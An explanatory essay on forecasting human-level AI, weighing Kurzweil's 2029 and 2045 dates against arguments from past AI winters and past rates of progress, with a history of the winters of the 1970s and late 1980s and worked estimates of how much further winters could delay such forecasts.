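# Forecasting human-level AI from AI winters and past rates of progress

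## The question and the two arguments for a late date

Human-level artificial intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from the next few years to several centuries from now. The best-known early dates come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who expects human-level AI in 2029 and an upheaval called the singularity in 2045.

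Forecasters who expect human-level AI to take much longer tend to make two arguments. The first is that AI research has gone through "winters", lasting falls in funding and interest after the field disappointed expectations, and that further winters would delay progress. The second is that most of the distance to human-level AI still lies ahead, and covering it at the past rate of progress would take a long time. The arguments rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the other is right, though people often conflate them.

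### What the dates refer to

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied it in a 1993 essay to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used it for technological change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. A singularity date is the year in which a forecaster expects AI-driven change to move beyond human control or understanding.

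Human-level AI is supposed to lead to the singularity through a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Anything that delays human-level AI therefore also delays this kind of singularity. Doubts about the singularity, however, don't imply that human-level AI will arrive late. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the explosive growth afterwards, so his argument is compatible with human-level AI in 2029.

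Even for human-level AI alone, a change of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave all occupations an even chance of becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw attention to this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore cite the same survey for very different dates. The gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues say the later date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but "automatable" describes what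 machines could do, whether or not employers use them. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap.

Forecasts of AGI tend to give earlier dates when they define it less strictly. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues describe as a lower bar than many common definitions. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy. Electricity, for example, took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

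### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil forecasts an AI in 2029 that can match any person at any task. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is critical of his ideas, quotes both forecasts. Kurzweil bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress accelerates because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. In his account, a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves exponentially until it reaches its limits, and then a new method replaces it. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time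 he wrote. He held that the rate of technical progress as a whole also doubles about every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 calendar years.

The last figure follows from simple arithmetic. Ten years at double speed produce 20 years of progress, ten at four times the speed produce 40, and five at eight times the speed produce another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25. This calculation applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the same progress takes about 30 years, which is not much longer.

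The unit is a bigger problem. Anyone can look up computing speed per dollar, but not a "year of progress" in technology as a whole. Kurzweil's evidence for the latter is a list of milestones in evolution and technology that crowd together towards the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that the list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the periodic table, none of which fits the pattern. People also remember more of what happened recently, so almost any list of memorable events will bunch up near the date it was compiled. This objection doesn't undermine the computing trend, but extending that trend to everything else needs other evidence.

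### Allen and Greaves's reply

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked that step in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), published in *MIT Technology Review*. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". They described Kurzweil's law as an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, which, unlike a law of physics, can stop holding. Their main objection was that human-level AI needs cleverer programs, not just faster computers to run today's programs. They thought nobody could write those programs without first understanding human cognition scientifically, a task that had barely begun.

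Allen and Greaves also did not expect understanding of the brain to grow the way computing power does. Discoveries in brain science come irregularly, and progress is slowed by what they called a "complexity brake": as researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more elaborate.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by the research group AI Impacts, breaks the argument into three routes to the missing software: working out in detail how the brain functions, copying a brain from scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. Copying a brain, for example, would still require scientific understanding, because a scan is of little use to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave. AI Impacts objects that the argument contains no measurements.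 Even if progress is slow and much work remains, showing that the work will take more than 34 years requires estimates of how fast progress is and how much is left to do.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of his reply. He argued that the overall trend is highly predictable even though single inventions are not, just as the behaviour of a gas can be predicted when the path of a single molecule cannot. He also denied that the brain is as intricate as Allen supposed. Its design has to fit into the genome, which holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of its 100 trillion or so connections must repeat a much smaller number of patterns. He added that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

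The gas comparison shows that a total can be regular when its parts are not, but it gives no reason to think that this particular total will stay regular for another three decades. The remark about AI doing without brain science has held up much better. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2022 that found that the capabilities of AI models rise fairly predictably with the computing resources that go into them. Researchers found and exploited this pattern without a theory of human cognition, so the claim that software must wait for neuroscience now looks weak. The pattern does not answer the more general complaint that past rates need not continue, which applies to sceptics who extrapolate just as much as to Kurzweil.

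### The premises of the late-date case

Anyone who wants an actual late date has to supply the numbers that Allen and Greaves left out. Spelled out in full, the case has five premises:

1. Researchers can measure the distance to human-level AI.
2. They have covered a known share of that distance in a known time.
3. The future rate of progress will equal the past rate.
4. Winters will recur.
5. Each winter costs a definite number of years.

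Premises 1 to 3 are enough to give a date, without any premise about AI winters. If researchers have covered a share *f* of the distance in *t* years, the rest will take *t* × (1 − *f*) / *f* years. For example, if they covered a tenth of it in 25 years, the remaining nine tenths will take 25 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 225 years. The economist Robin Hanson made an estimate of this kind by asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come.

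Premises 4 and 5 yield a delay, which must be added to a forecast made some other way. Two winters that each delayed progress by six years would move Kurzweil's 2029 to 2041, and would lengthen a wait of 225 years to 237. A forecaster who believes in winters but does not think anyone can measure the distance to human-level AI can only adjust other people's dates.

Treating the two arguments as one blurs the reasoning and can count the same slow years twice. Suppose six of the 25 years in the example fell in a winter. The average rate over the period already includes that slowdown, so projecting it forward assumes slowdowns in the same proportion. A forecaster who then adds years for future winters counts them a second time. Adding those years makes sense only if the past rate comes from good years alone, or if winters will be more frequent or severe than in the past.

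Forecasts of early dates often leave out premises 4 and 5. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement. They also call another winter plausible, naming a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes. Assuming continued progress is a fair way to limit the scope of a report, but it is not evidence against winters.

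### Extrapolation and the outside view

Premise 3 can be read in two ways. Suppose some measure of AI ability rose from 1 to 2 over the past decade. If the same rate means adding the same amount, the measure will reach 3 a decade from now. If it means the same percentage growth, the measure will reach 4. Thorstad calls the first absolute growth and the second relative growth.

Linear extrapolation assumes that each future year adds as much progress as an average past year did. The 225-year figure above rests on this assumption. Covering a tenth of the distance in 25 years is 0.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate the remaining 90 points take 225 years.

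Exponential extrapolation assumes that a measure will keep growing by the same factor in each equal period. Something that doubles every two years doubles ten times in 20 years, growing about a thousandfold. The method can also give a late date if growth is slow. By Thorstad's figures, a quantity that grows by 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

A short record often cannot show whether growth is linear or exponential. *Machines of Loving Grace* compares one person who earns a dollar a day with another who starts with a dollar and doubles it daily. They have $3 and $4 on the third day, and $11 and $1,024 on the eleventh. With a little noise in the accounts, someone who saw only the first three days would have trouble telling the two apart.

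A long record of growth doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue either. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even when a trend lasts for decades, it may depend on increasing effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad, citing work by economists, reports that by the end of that period each unit of research effort achieved about an eighteenth of what it had at the start. Chipmakers maintained the pace by spending far more on research. Extrapolating such a trend assumes that spending will keep growing, but spending falls in an AI winter.

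Taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out and setting aside the details of the present one. If ten earlier bridges of the same type took seven years on average, the outside view estimate for the eleventh is about seven years, even if its engineers promise to finish in three. For AI forecasts, the similar cases are earlier predictions of AI, and their record is poor. In 1962, I. J. Good thought that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978. In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Sarma and colleagues mention a pattern, drawn from a limited set of data, in which forecasters place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the forecast.

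It is difficult to choose which past cases to compare with a forecast of human-level AI. A forecast for the 2030s looks like another in a series of failed predictions when compared with earlier forecasts of thinking machines, but it looks less strange when compared with technologies that improved steadily for decades. Sarma and colleagues go further, arguing that historical analogies are of limited value because AGI has no precedent. That caution also applies to premise 4, an outside-view claim based on two similar cases by the conventional count, the AI winters of 1974–80 and 1987–93.

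## What an AI winter is, and whether winters come in cycles

Historians disagree about whether the first of the two conventionally recognized AI winters happened and when the second ended. Both disputes depend partly on what counts as a lasting fall in funding and interest.

### Telling a winter from other setbacks

A fall in the stock market is not by itself an AI winter. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and can halve while research budgets hold steady. Shares in British railways lost about 60 percent of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the railways still transformed the country.

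A plateau in capabilities is not a winter either, because funding can continue even when systems stop improving or improve less than people had hoped. Self-driving cars repeatedly arrived later than their makers had announced, yet companies working on them raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade.

The "hype cycle", a chart popularised by the consulting firm Gartner, is closer to the idea of a winter. It shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, sinking into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing slowly as people find practical uses. But the chart tracks expectations, not money, and it always ends in a recovery. It also has no fixed timescale, so forecasters can't use it to predict how long a trough will last.

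Words like "lasting" and "interest" are vague enough that people can disagree about whether a given slump counts. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a stricter test, under which a winter has come if annual global investment in AI falls by at least half. He gave this a 5 percent chance of happening by 2030, though he acknowledged that his blog post did little to make the number robust. His main reason was that the earlier winters followed a failure to produce impressive results, whereas the systems of 2023 already worked well enough to attract many users. He thought the most likely technical causes of a new winter were that larger models would stop getting better, that they would keep failing on problems unlike their training data, or that companies would run out of good data.

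As Grunewald acknowledged, his test counts some events that few people would call a winter. It sets no minimum length, so one bad year is enough. By his figures, corporate investment in AI fell by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, just short of his threshold, during what people now remember as a boom. A minimum duration, such as three years below half the earlier peak, would exclude such a dip. The test is also hard to apply to the 1970s and 1980s, because comparable investment figures for those decades are scarce.

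### The winter of 1974–80

The first winter came after leading researchers had made forecasts with deadlines. Herbert Simon, a founder of the AI laboratory at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do by 1985. Marvin Minsky, his counterpart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

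Researchers had a financial reason to talk this way. AI had almost no commercial products and needed expensive computers, so it depended on a few public sponsors, above all the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The roboticist Hans Moravec later described a web of increasing exaggeration, in which researchers who had promised the agency too much felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

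The first funding cuts were in machine translation. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had demonstrated a machine that translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation before ALPAC, a government-appointed panel, concluded in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Funding stopped soon afterwards.

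In 1973, the British mathematician James Lighthill completed a broader review of AI for the Science Research Council. He concluded that the field had missed its grand objectives and stressed the problem of "combinatorial explosion". The number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method can succeed on a toy example but be too slow for a real one. British AI research shrank to a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983. American laboratories lost funding too. Moravec recalled talk at DARPA of teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

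Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects much of this story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). By his account, the Science Research Council wanted Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing support from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and it remains unclear whether the report caused a collapse anywhere else. In the United States, Congress had restricted ARPA to research with a direct military purpose because it was concerned, during the Vietnam War, about the military's power over universities. At least some of the cuts therefore had little to do with broken promises about AI.

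Haigh then looks at the size of the field. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the supposed depth of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew about 23 percent a year during the winter, compared with about 19 percent a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also rose through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period usually described as a golden age.

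Membership of an interest group is a weak measure of research, since people can join without doing any. But the group nearly tripled in size, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of an AI winter that requires interest to fall as well as funding. The cuts were most severe at a few famous laboratories, and Haigh points out that people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The 1970s were a winter for those laboratories and for Britain, but probably not for AI as a whole.

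### The winter that began in 1987

The next boom grew out of expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained by interviewing human specialists. The best-known, XCON, turned customers' computer orders into detailed configurations for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release contained 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan committed $850 million to its "Fifth Generation" project, which aimed to build computers that could converse and reason. The United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, and by 1985 corporations around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI. *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005) describes how the boom increased conference attendance and brought substantial income to the American Association for Artificial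 Intelligence (AAAI), the field's new professional society.

The phrase "AI winter" became known through a panel at the 1984 AAAI meeting, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, sketched a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed, Japan gave up its own effort, every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some colleagues called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He immediately added that he did not think even a milder version very likely, though later accounts often treat the panel as having predicted the crash.

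Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried and described how a crash could happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people to staff them. Those groups would deliver less than their employers expected, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and the government would withdraw its funding after companies withdrew theirs. DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, disagreed. He said government funding was hard to start but likely to continue for a while once started.

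Despite Ohlander's reassurance, DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, a flagship of its programme, at the end of 1987. The same year saw the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language AI researchers favoured. That market had been worth about half a billion dollars, but ordinary workstations could now do the same work for less. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its original goals.

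Expert systems had also turned out to be expensive, because companies had to hire experts to maintain them. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Unlike the 1970s, this episode meets every part of the definition: high expectations, failed products, lost funding and a long loss of interest.

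The conventional end date of 1993 is less certain. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that concern about a winter continued in 1993–95. Haigh calls the whole period a "two-decade slump". If he is right, the second winter lasted more than three times as long as the usual estimate of six years.

### How far the field fell, and what continued

Histories of the winters mostly describe individual contracts and companies, so it is hard to say how far total funding fell, but measures of interest are easier to find. Haigh reports that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, and the rate was still falling. In *Between the Booms*, a third column in *Communications of the ACM*, he adds that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. From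 1995 to 2010, nobody won the ACM's Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in AI.

Some of this decline was a change of name. Companies kept using rules to automate decisions but called it "business logic", and researchers who trained neural networks preferred the term "machine learning". People in the field joke that once a program works, it is no longer called AI. Phillips (1999) used a version of the joke, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, as the title of a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. Counting uses of the term "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerates how much of the work stopped.

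The important quantity for a forecaster is the winter rate, which is the speed of progress during a winter divided by its speed during a summer, when funding is normal or rising. A rate of 0 would mean that progress stopped, and a rate of 1 that the winter made no difference. Nobody has measured it directly. The nearest thing to evidence is a list of what researchers achieved while the field was out of favour, and several of those achievements turned out to be more important than expert systems.

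Work on speech at IBM went on through both winters. Starting in the 1970s, a group under Fred Jelinek used large collections of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, having given up on writing down the rules of English. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s the group applied similar methods to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing language. Usable dictation software for home computers was available by the end of the 1990s. Today's language models use a very different kind of network, but they also learn by predicting words from large amounts of text.

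Two other lines of research advanced after 1987. Judea Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks in 1988. These networks let a program update probabilities as evidence comes in, whereas earlier systems had mostly treated statements as either true or false. Researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR put the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on that system, later shared a Turing Award for helping develop the neural networks behind the current boom.

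This record shows that the winter rate was above 0, but not what it was. Haigh suggests that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. If so, a winter can even help some lines of research. But he also notes that grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Nobody can know what those missing researchers would have discovered. A list of successes also leaves out the projects that were cut short, so it makes the winter look milder than it was.

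Another difficulty is that much of the successful work was not paid for from AI budgets, so cuts to those budgets during the winter could hardly slow it. IBM did not regard Jelinek's group as doing AI, and many neural network researchers worked in engineering or psychology departments. The rate of progress towards human-level AI in those years therefore depended partly on money that no history of AI funding includes. It also depended on computers, which kept getting cheaper and better regardless of AI grants.

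### Cases that strain the definition

Neural network research had its own winter. Frank Rosenblatt built an image-recognising machine called the Perceptron in the late 1950s, and the *New York Times* reported expectations that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a network with one layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Funding for neural networks was hard to find throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, and a leading 1983 textbook dismissed the approach in two sentences.

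That history fits the definition well, except that it concerns one part of AI while the field as a whole was growing. The recovery also came at a different time from the wider field's. Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, just before money for expert systems disappeared, and the research conference that became the field's largest began in 1987, the first year of the second winter.

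If winters in a single subfield count, there have been more than two, including those in machine translation from 1966 and neural networks from 1969. But a forecaster who counts these to show that winters are common should also accept that most of them are small, since researchers and sponsors can move to whichever approach is in favour. Assuming that each small winter delays progress as much as a large one would exaggerate the total delay.

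The Semantic Web is also a difficult case for the definition of an AI winter, because it was a disappointment that did not cause AI funding to collapse. Around 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his collaborators proposed labelling the contents of web pages so that programs could understand and combine them. The more ambitious versions of this plan, in which software agents would run people's errands across the web, did not come about, but some of the techniques survived in the databases that search engines use. Anyone who uses past disappointments to predict future winters has to count cases like this one, where no winter followed.

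The usual dates for AI winters mostly describe the United States and Britain. Lighthill's report preceded deep cuts in Britain, but the field kept growing internationally. Haigh notes that South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the second winter. This matters for forecasting because AI research now has large sponsors in other countries.

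### Why two winters cannot show a cycle

People often say that AI goes through cycles. In the loose sense, this means only that good times have alternated with bad ones. To predict when the next winter will come, a forecaster also needs the interval between winters to be roughly constant.

The two conventionally recognized AI winters began in 1974 and 1987, 13 years apart. That single interval is no evidence of regularity, because it takes at least two intervals to see whether the spacing is stable. If winters did arrive every 13 years, others should have begun in 2000 and 2013. In 2000 the field had little room to decline, since attendance at AI conferences had only just reached its lowest point. By 2013 a new boom was under way, following the success of a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest the year before.

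Hanson, an economist, claims that bursts of excitement about automation return about every thirty years, and he lists the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2010s. The intervals between these bursts are roughly 30, 20 and 30 years, an average of about 27. This is better evidence of a rhythm than two winters. If the first and last bursts were fixed 80 years apart and the other two fell at random between them, all three intervals would be 20 years or longer only one time in sixteen, so the bursts are more evenly spaced than chance would usually make them.

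Still, whoever draws up such a list decides what belongs on it. They would probably count two waves of excitement a few years apart as one, which alone makes the gaps look more even. Dating the bursts by decade also means that each interval could be off by almost ten years either way. The series also tracks excitement rather than funding. The burst of the 1930s came before electronic computers, let alone AI research, so no AI winter could have followed it. If the pattern did hold, it would suggest another burst of excitement around 2040, but it wouldn't show whether a winter would come first.

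### Estimating the chance of another winter

A forecaster can estimate how likely winters are without assuming a cycle. One simple method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century for events with a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next trial at

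(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that the event has the same probability in every trial, that the trials are independent, and that before seeing any data, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It works like adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. This prevents absurd estimates when the record is short. If a strange coin has been tossed once and landed heads, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads, rather than 1.

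For AI winters, each year in which a winter could have begun is a trial. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field under its present name in 1956, 70 years before 2026. Subtracting 12 years of winter leaves 58 years, in which two winters began. The estimated probability of a winter beginning in a given year is therefore (2 + 1)/(58 + 2) = 3/60, or 5 percent. At that rate, the probability of twenty years without a new winter is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the probability of at least one is about 64 percent.

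Another forecaster might argue that AI before 1993 was so different that only later years are relevant. No winter has begun in the 33 years since then, so the rule gives a 1/35 chance of one beginning each year, or about 3 percent, and a 44 percent chance over twenty years. The table applies the rule to each of Haigh's versions of the history, taking 2010 as the end of his long slump.

| Reading of the record | Winters begun | Years in which one could have begun | Chance per year | Chance within 20 years |
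|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two winters, 1974–80 and 1987–93 | 2 | 58 | 5.0% | 64% |
| Only the years since 1993 | 0 | 33 | 2.9% | 44% |
| One winter, 1987–93 | 1 | 64 | 3.0% | 46% |
| One winter, 1987–2010 | 1 | 47 | 4.1% | 57% |

Disputes about the history of AI winters affect the forecast less than one might expect. Someone who doesn't count the first winter would still put the chance of another by the mid-2040s at close to 50%.

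The twenty-year figures are slightly too high because they assume a fixed yearly probability, when each further year without a winter should lower it. Accounting for this reduces the figures from 64 to 59 percent and from 44 to 37 percent.

The imaginary trials are a more serious concern. In the first row of the table, one of the three winters in the numerator is imaginary. The observed frequency, two winters in 58 years, would give a probability of 3.4 percent a year and about 50 percent over twenty years. In the second row, the only winter is the imaginary one, so the estimate mostly reflects how short the 33-year period is. That period also starts just after the last known winter ended, so it necessarily excludes that winter.

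The assumption that every year carries the same risk is probably wrong as well. Funding can only collapse after it has risen, so a winter could hardly have begun in 1996. Most of the 33 quiet years since 1993 came before the present boom or early in it, so they are weak evidence about how booms end. Counting booms instead of years gives a probability that the current boom will end in a winter, but not when. On the conventional history, both earlier booms ended in winters, so the rule gives 3/4. On Haigh's history, only one of them did, so the rule gives 1/2.

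Grunewald's 5 percent by 2030 is far below any of these estimates. Applied in 2023, the rule of succession would have given between 20 and 32 percent for the same seven years, depending on whether the count started in 1993 or 1956. The rule uses only the dates of past winters, while Grunewald relied on what he knew about current AI systems. His argument about useful products therefore has to be strong enough to justify the difference.

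### Overpromising as a common cause

Even if AI winters don't come at regular intervals, we can still expect another if whatever caused the earlier ones persists. The usual explanation is overpromising. In *Broken Promises*, Garvey (2018) writes that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts", and he traces the pattern to statements about what AI would one day become. A researcher who wins funding by promising future results also gives sponsors a standard they can later use against the field.

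Simon's deadlines and Moravec's account of DARPA proposals fit this explanation, as does a story Schank told at the 1984 panel. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. At the panel, he admitted that he hadn't. The incentives behind such promises outlasted the expert systems companies, since researchers and firms still compete for money by describing what their systems will do.

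But "always" covers only two completed booms, and the pattern looks stronger because people tend not to call a period of enthusiasm a boom in hindsight if it led to steady growth. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began in the same period as bold ideas of disputed practicality, work on both won Turing Awards, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. The database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. But most customers for expert systems could not build the skills they needed to use them.

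People made extravagant promises about other parts of computing too. Haigh observes that optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing eventually came true and were even surpassed. So overpromising alone does not produce a winter. It makes a field vulnerable, and a winter comes if the products stay well short of the promises for longer than sponsors will wait. Today's promises are easy to observe, but past winters give no information about how well present systems will fulfill them.

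## How far a series of winters would move the date

A forecaster who feels sure that another winter is coming still has to estimate how long it would delay human-level AI. The delay depends on more than the winter's length, because research continued through earlier winters. The worked examples below are simple arithmetic on stated assumptions and don't come from any published forecast.

### The cost of a single winter

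It helps to measure the remaining work in summer-years, where one summer-year is the progress researchers make in a year of normal or rising funding. During a winter that lasts *L* years at a winter rate of *s*, they complete *L* × *s* summer-years of work. With normal funding they would have completed *L*. The winter therefore delays the goal by

*L* × (1 − *s*) years.

Suppose human-level AI is 20 summer-years away, and a six-year winter with a winter rate of 0.25 begins after year 12, when eight summer-years of work remain. Researchers complete 1.5 of them during the winter, which ends after year 18, and need another 6.5 years for the rest. They reach the goal after 24.5 years, a delay of 4.5 years, as the formula predicts.

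The delay would be the same if the winter began after year 2. The starting date matters only if the winter is still under way when researchers reach the goal. If the same winter began after year 19, one summer-year of work would remain, which would take four years at a quarter of the normal speed. Researchers would reach the goal after 23 years, three years late instead of 4.5.

The speed of research during a winter matters as much as the winter's length. A six-year winter delays human-level AI by six years if research stops completely, but by only 18 months if research continues at three quarters of its normal speed. At that speed, even a 20-year winter causes a delay of only five years.

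The historical evidence about the winter rate is mixed. Work in the field clearly continued during the supposed first winter. Haigh's history of the period in *Communications of the ACM* reports that nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint AI Conference in 1977, in the middle of that winter. During the second winter, however, many researchers gave up on human-level AI as a goal. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, saw a retreat into specialised problems and observed that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", a remark Haigh quotes in a later column in the same magazine. If human-level AI requires people to work on it directly, the winter rate for that goal was lower than for AI in general. But some specialised work, on speech and handwriting, later fed into today's general systems.

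Because the rate of progress is so uncertain, it is useful to assume that progress stops completely during a winter. This assumption gives the longest delay that a winter of a given length can cause, unless the field loses ground or takes time to recover afterwards.

### Winters that keep coming

By the conventional dates, AI winters took up 12 of the 37 years from 1956 to 1993. If that pattern repeated forever and work stopped completely during each winter, researchers would need 37 years to do 25 years of work. Any wait for human-level AI would then be about 1.5 times (37/25) as long as it would be without winters.

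Kurzweil's forecasts make a convenient test because he still stands by both 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian news report, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). The later date is 19 years from 2026. Multiplying that by 37/25 gives 28 years, which moves the date from 2045 to 2054.

The 37-year period makes winters look more common than they have been, because it ends just as a winter ended. Extending it to 2026 adds 33 years without a winter, by the conventional dates. Haigh's reading has the opposite effect, because the single slump he describes in *Communications of the ACM* lasted much longer than either conventional winter. The table shows the same calculation for each version, assuming Haigh's slump ended in 2010.

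| Reading of the record | Winter years | Total years | Each wait becomes | 2045 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional winters, counted to 1993 | 12 | 37 | 1.48 times as long | 2054 |
| Conventional winters, counted to 2026 | 12 | 70 | 1.21 times as long | 2049 |
| Haigh's single winter, counted to 2010 | 23 | 54 | 1.74 times as long | 2059 |
| Haigh's single winter, counted to 2026 | 23 | 70 | 1.49 times as long | 2054 |

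The dates differ by only ten years, and all of them are probably too late, since research did not stop during any of these winters. If research continued at half speed throughout Haigh's slump, for example, the date in the third row would be 2050 instead of 2059.

Delaying a forecast by a century would take about 17 six-year winters with no progress at all. To push 2045 back to 2145, winters would have to fill 100 of the next 119 years, or 84 percent of the time. By the conventional dates, they filled 32 percent of the 37 years to 1993, the period most affected by winters. At that share, winters would add a century only to a forecast that put human-level AI more than 200 years away even without winters. Winters like those of the past therefore move a date by years or decades, and a forecast of several centuries has to come from a slow underlying rate of progress.

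A single winter could in principle last much longer than any in the past, though the history of other technologies is somewhat reassuring. Li (2026), in a paper published by the US Federal Reserve, notes that many technologies that transformed economies, such as nineteenth-century canals and railways, also brought heavy overinvestment. The economics website EconoFact adds that earlier waves of technology went through busts even when the innovations eventually became foundational. A bust therefore need not be permanent, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often one is, because they include only technologies that recovered.

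### Winters that come at random

Under the repeating pattern, winters follow a timetable, but two cases are too few to establish one. A forecaster can instead give every summer-year the same chance of ending in a winter. For the conventional history, the rule of succession gives a chance of 5 percent. If each winter stops progress completely for six years, each summer-year of remaining work adds an expected delay of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 years. The expected delay is then 1.5 years if five summer-years remain and nine years if 30 remain.

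With five summer-years of work left, the expected delay of 18 months is an average that matches no possible outcome. There is a 77 percent chance that no winter comes and no time is lost, and a 23 percent chance of losing six years or more.

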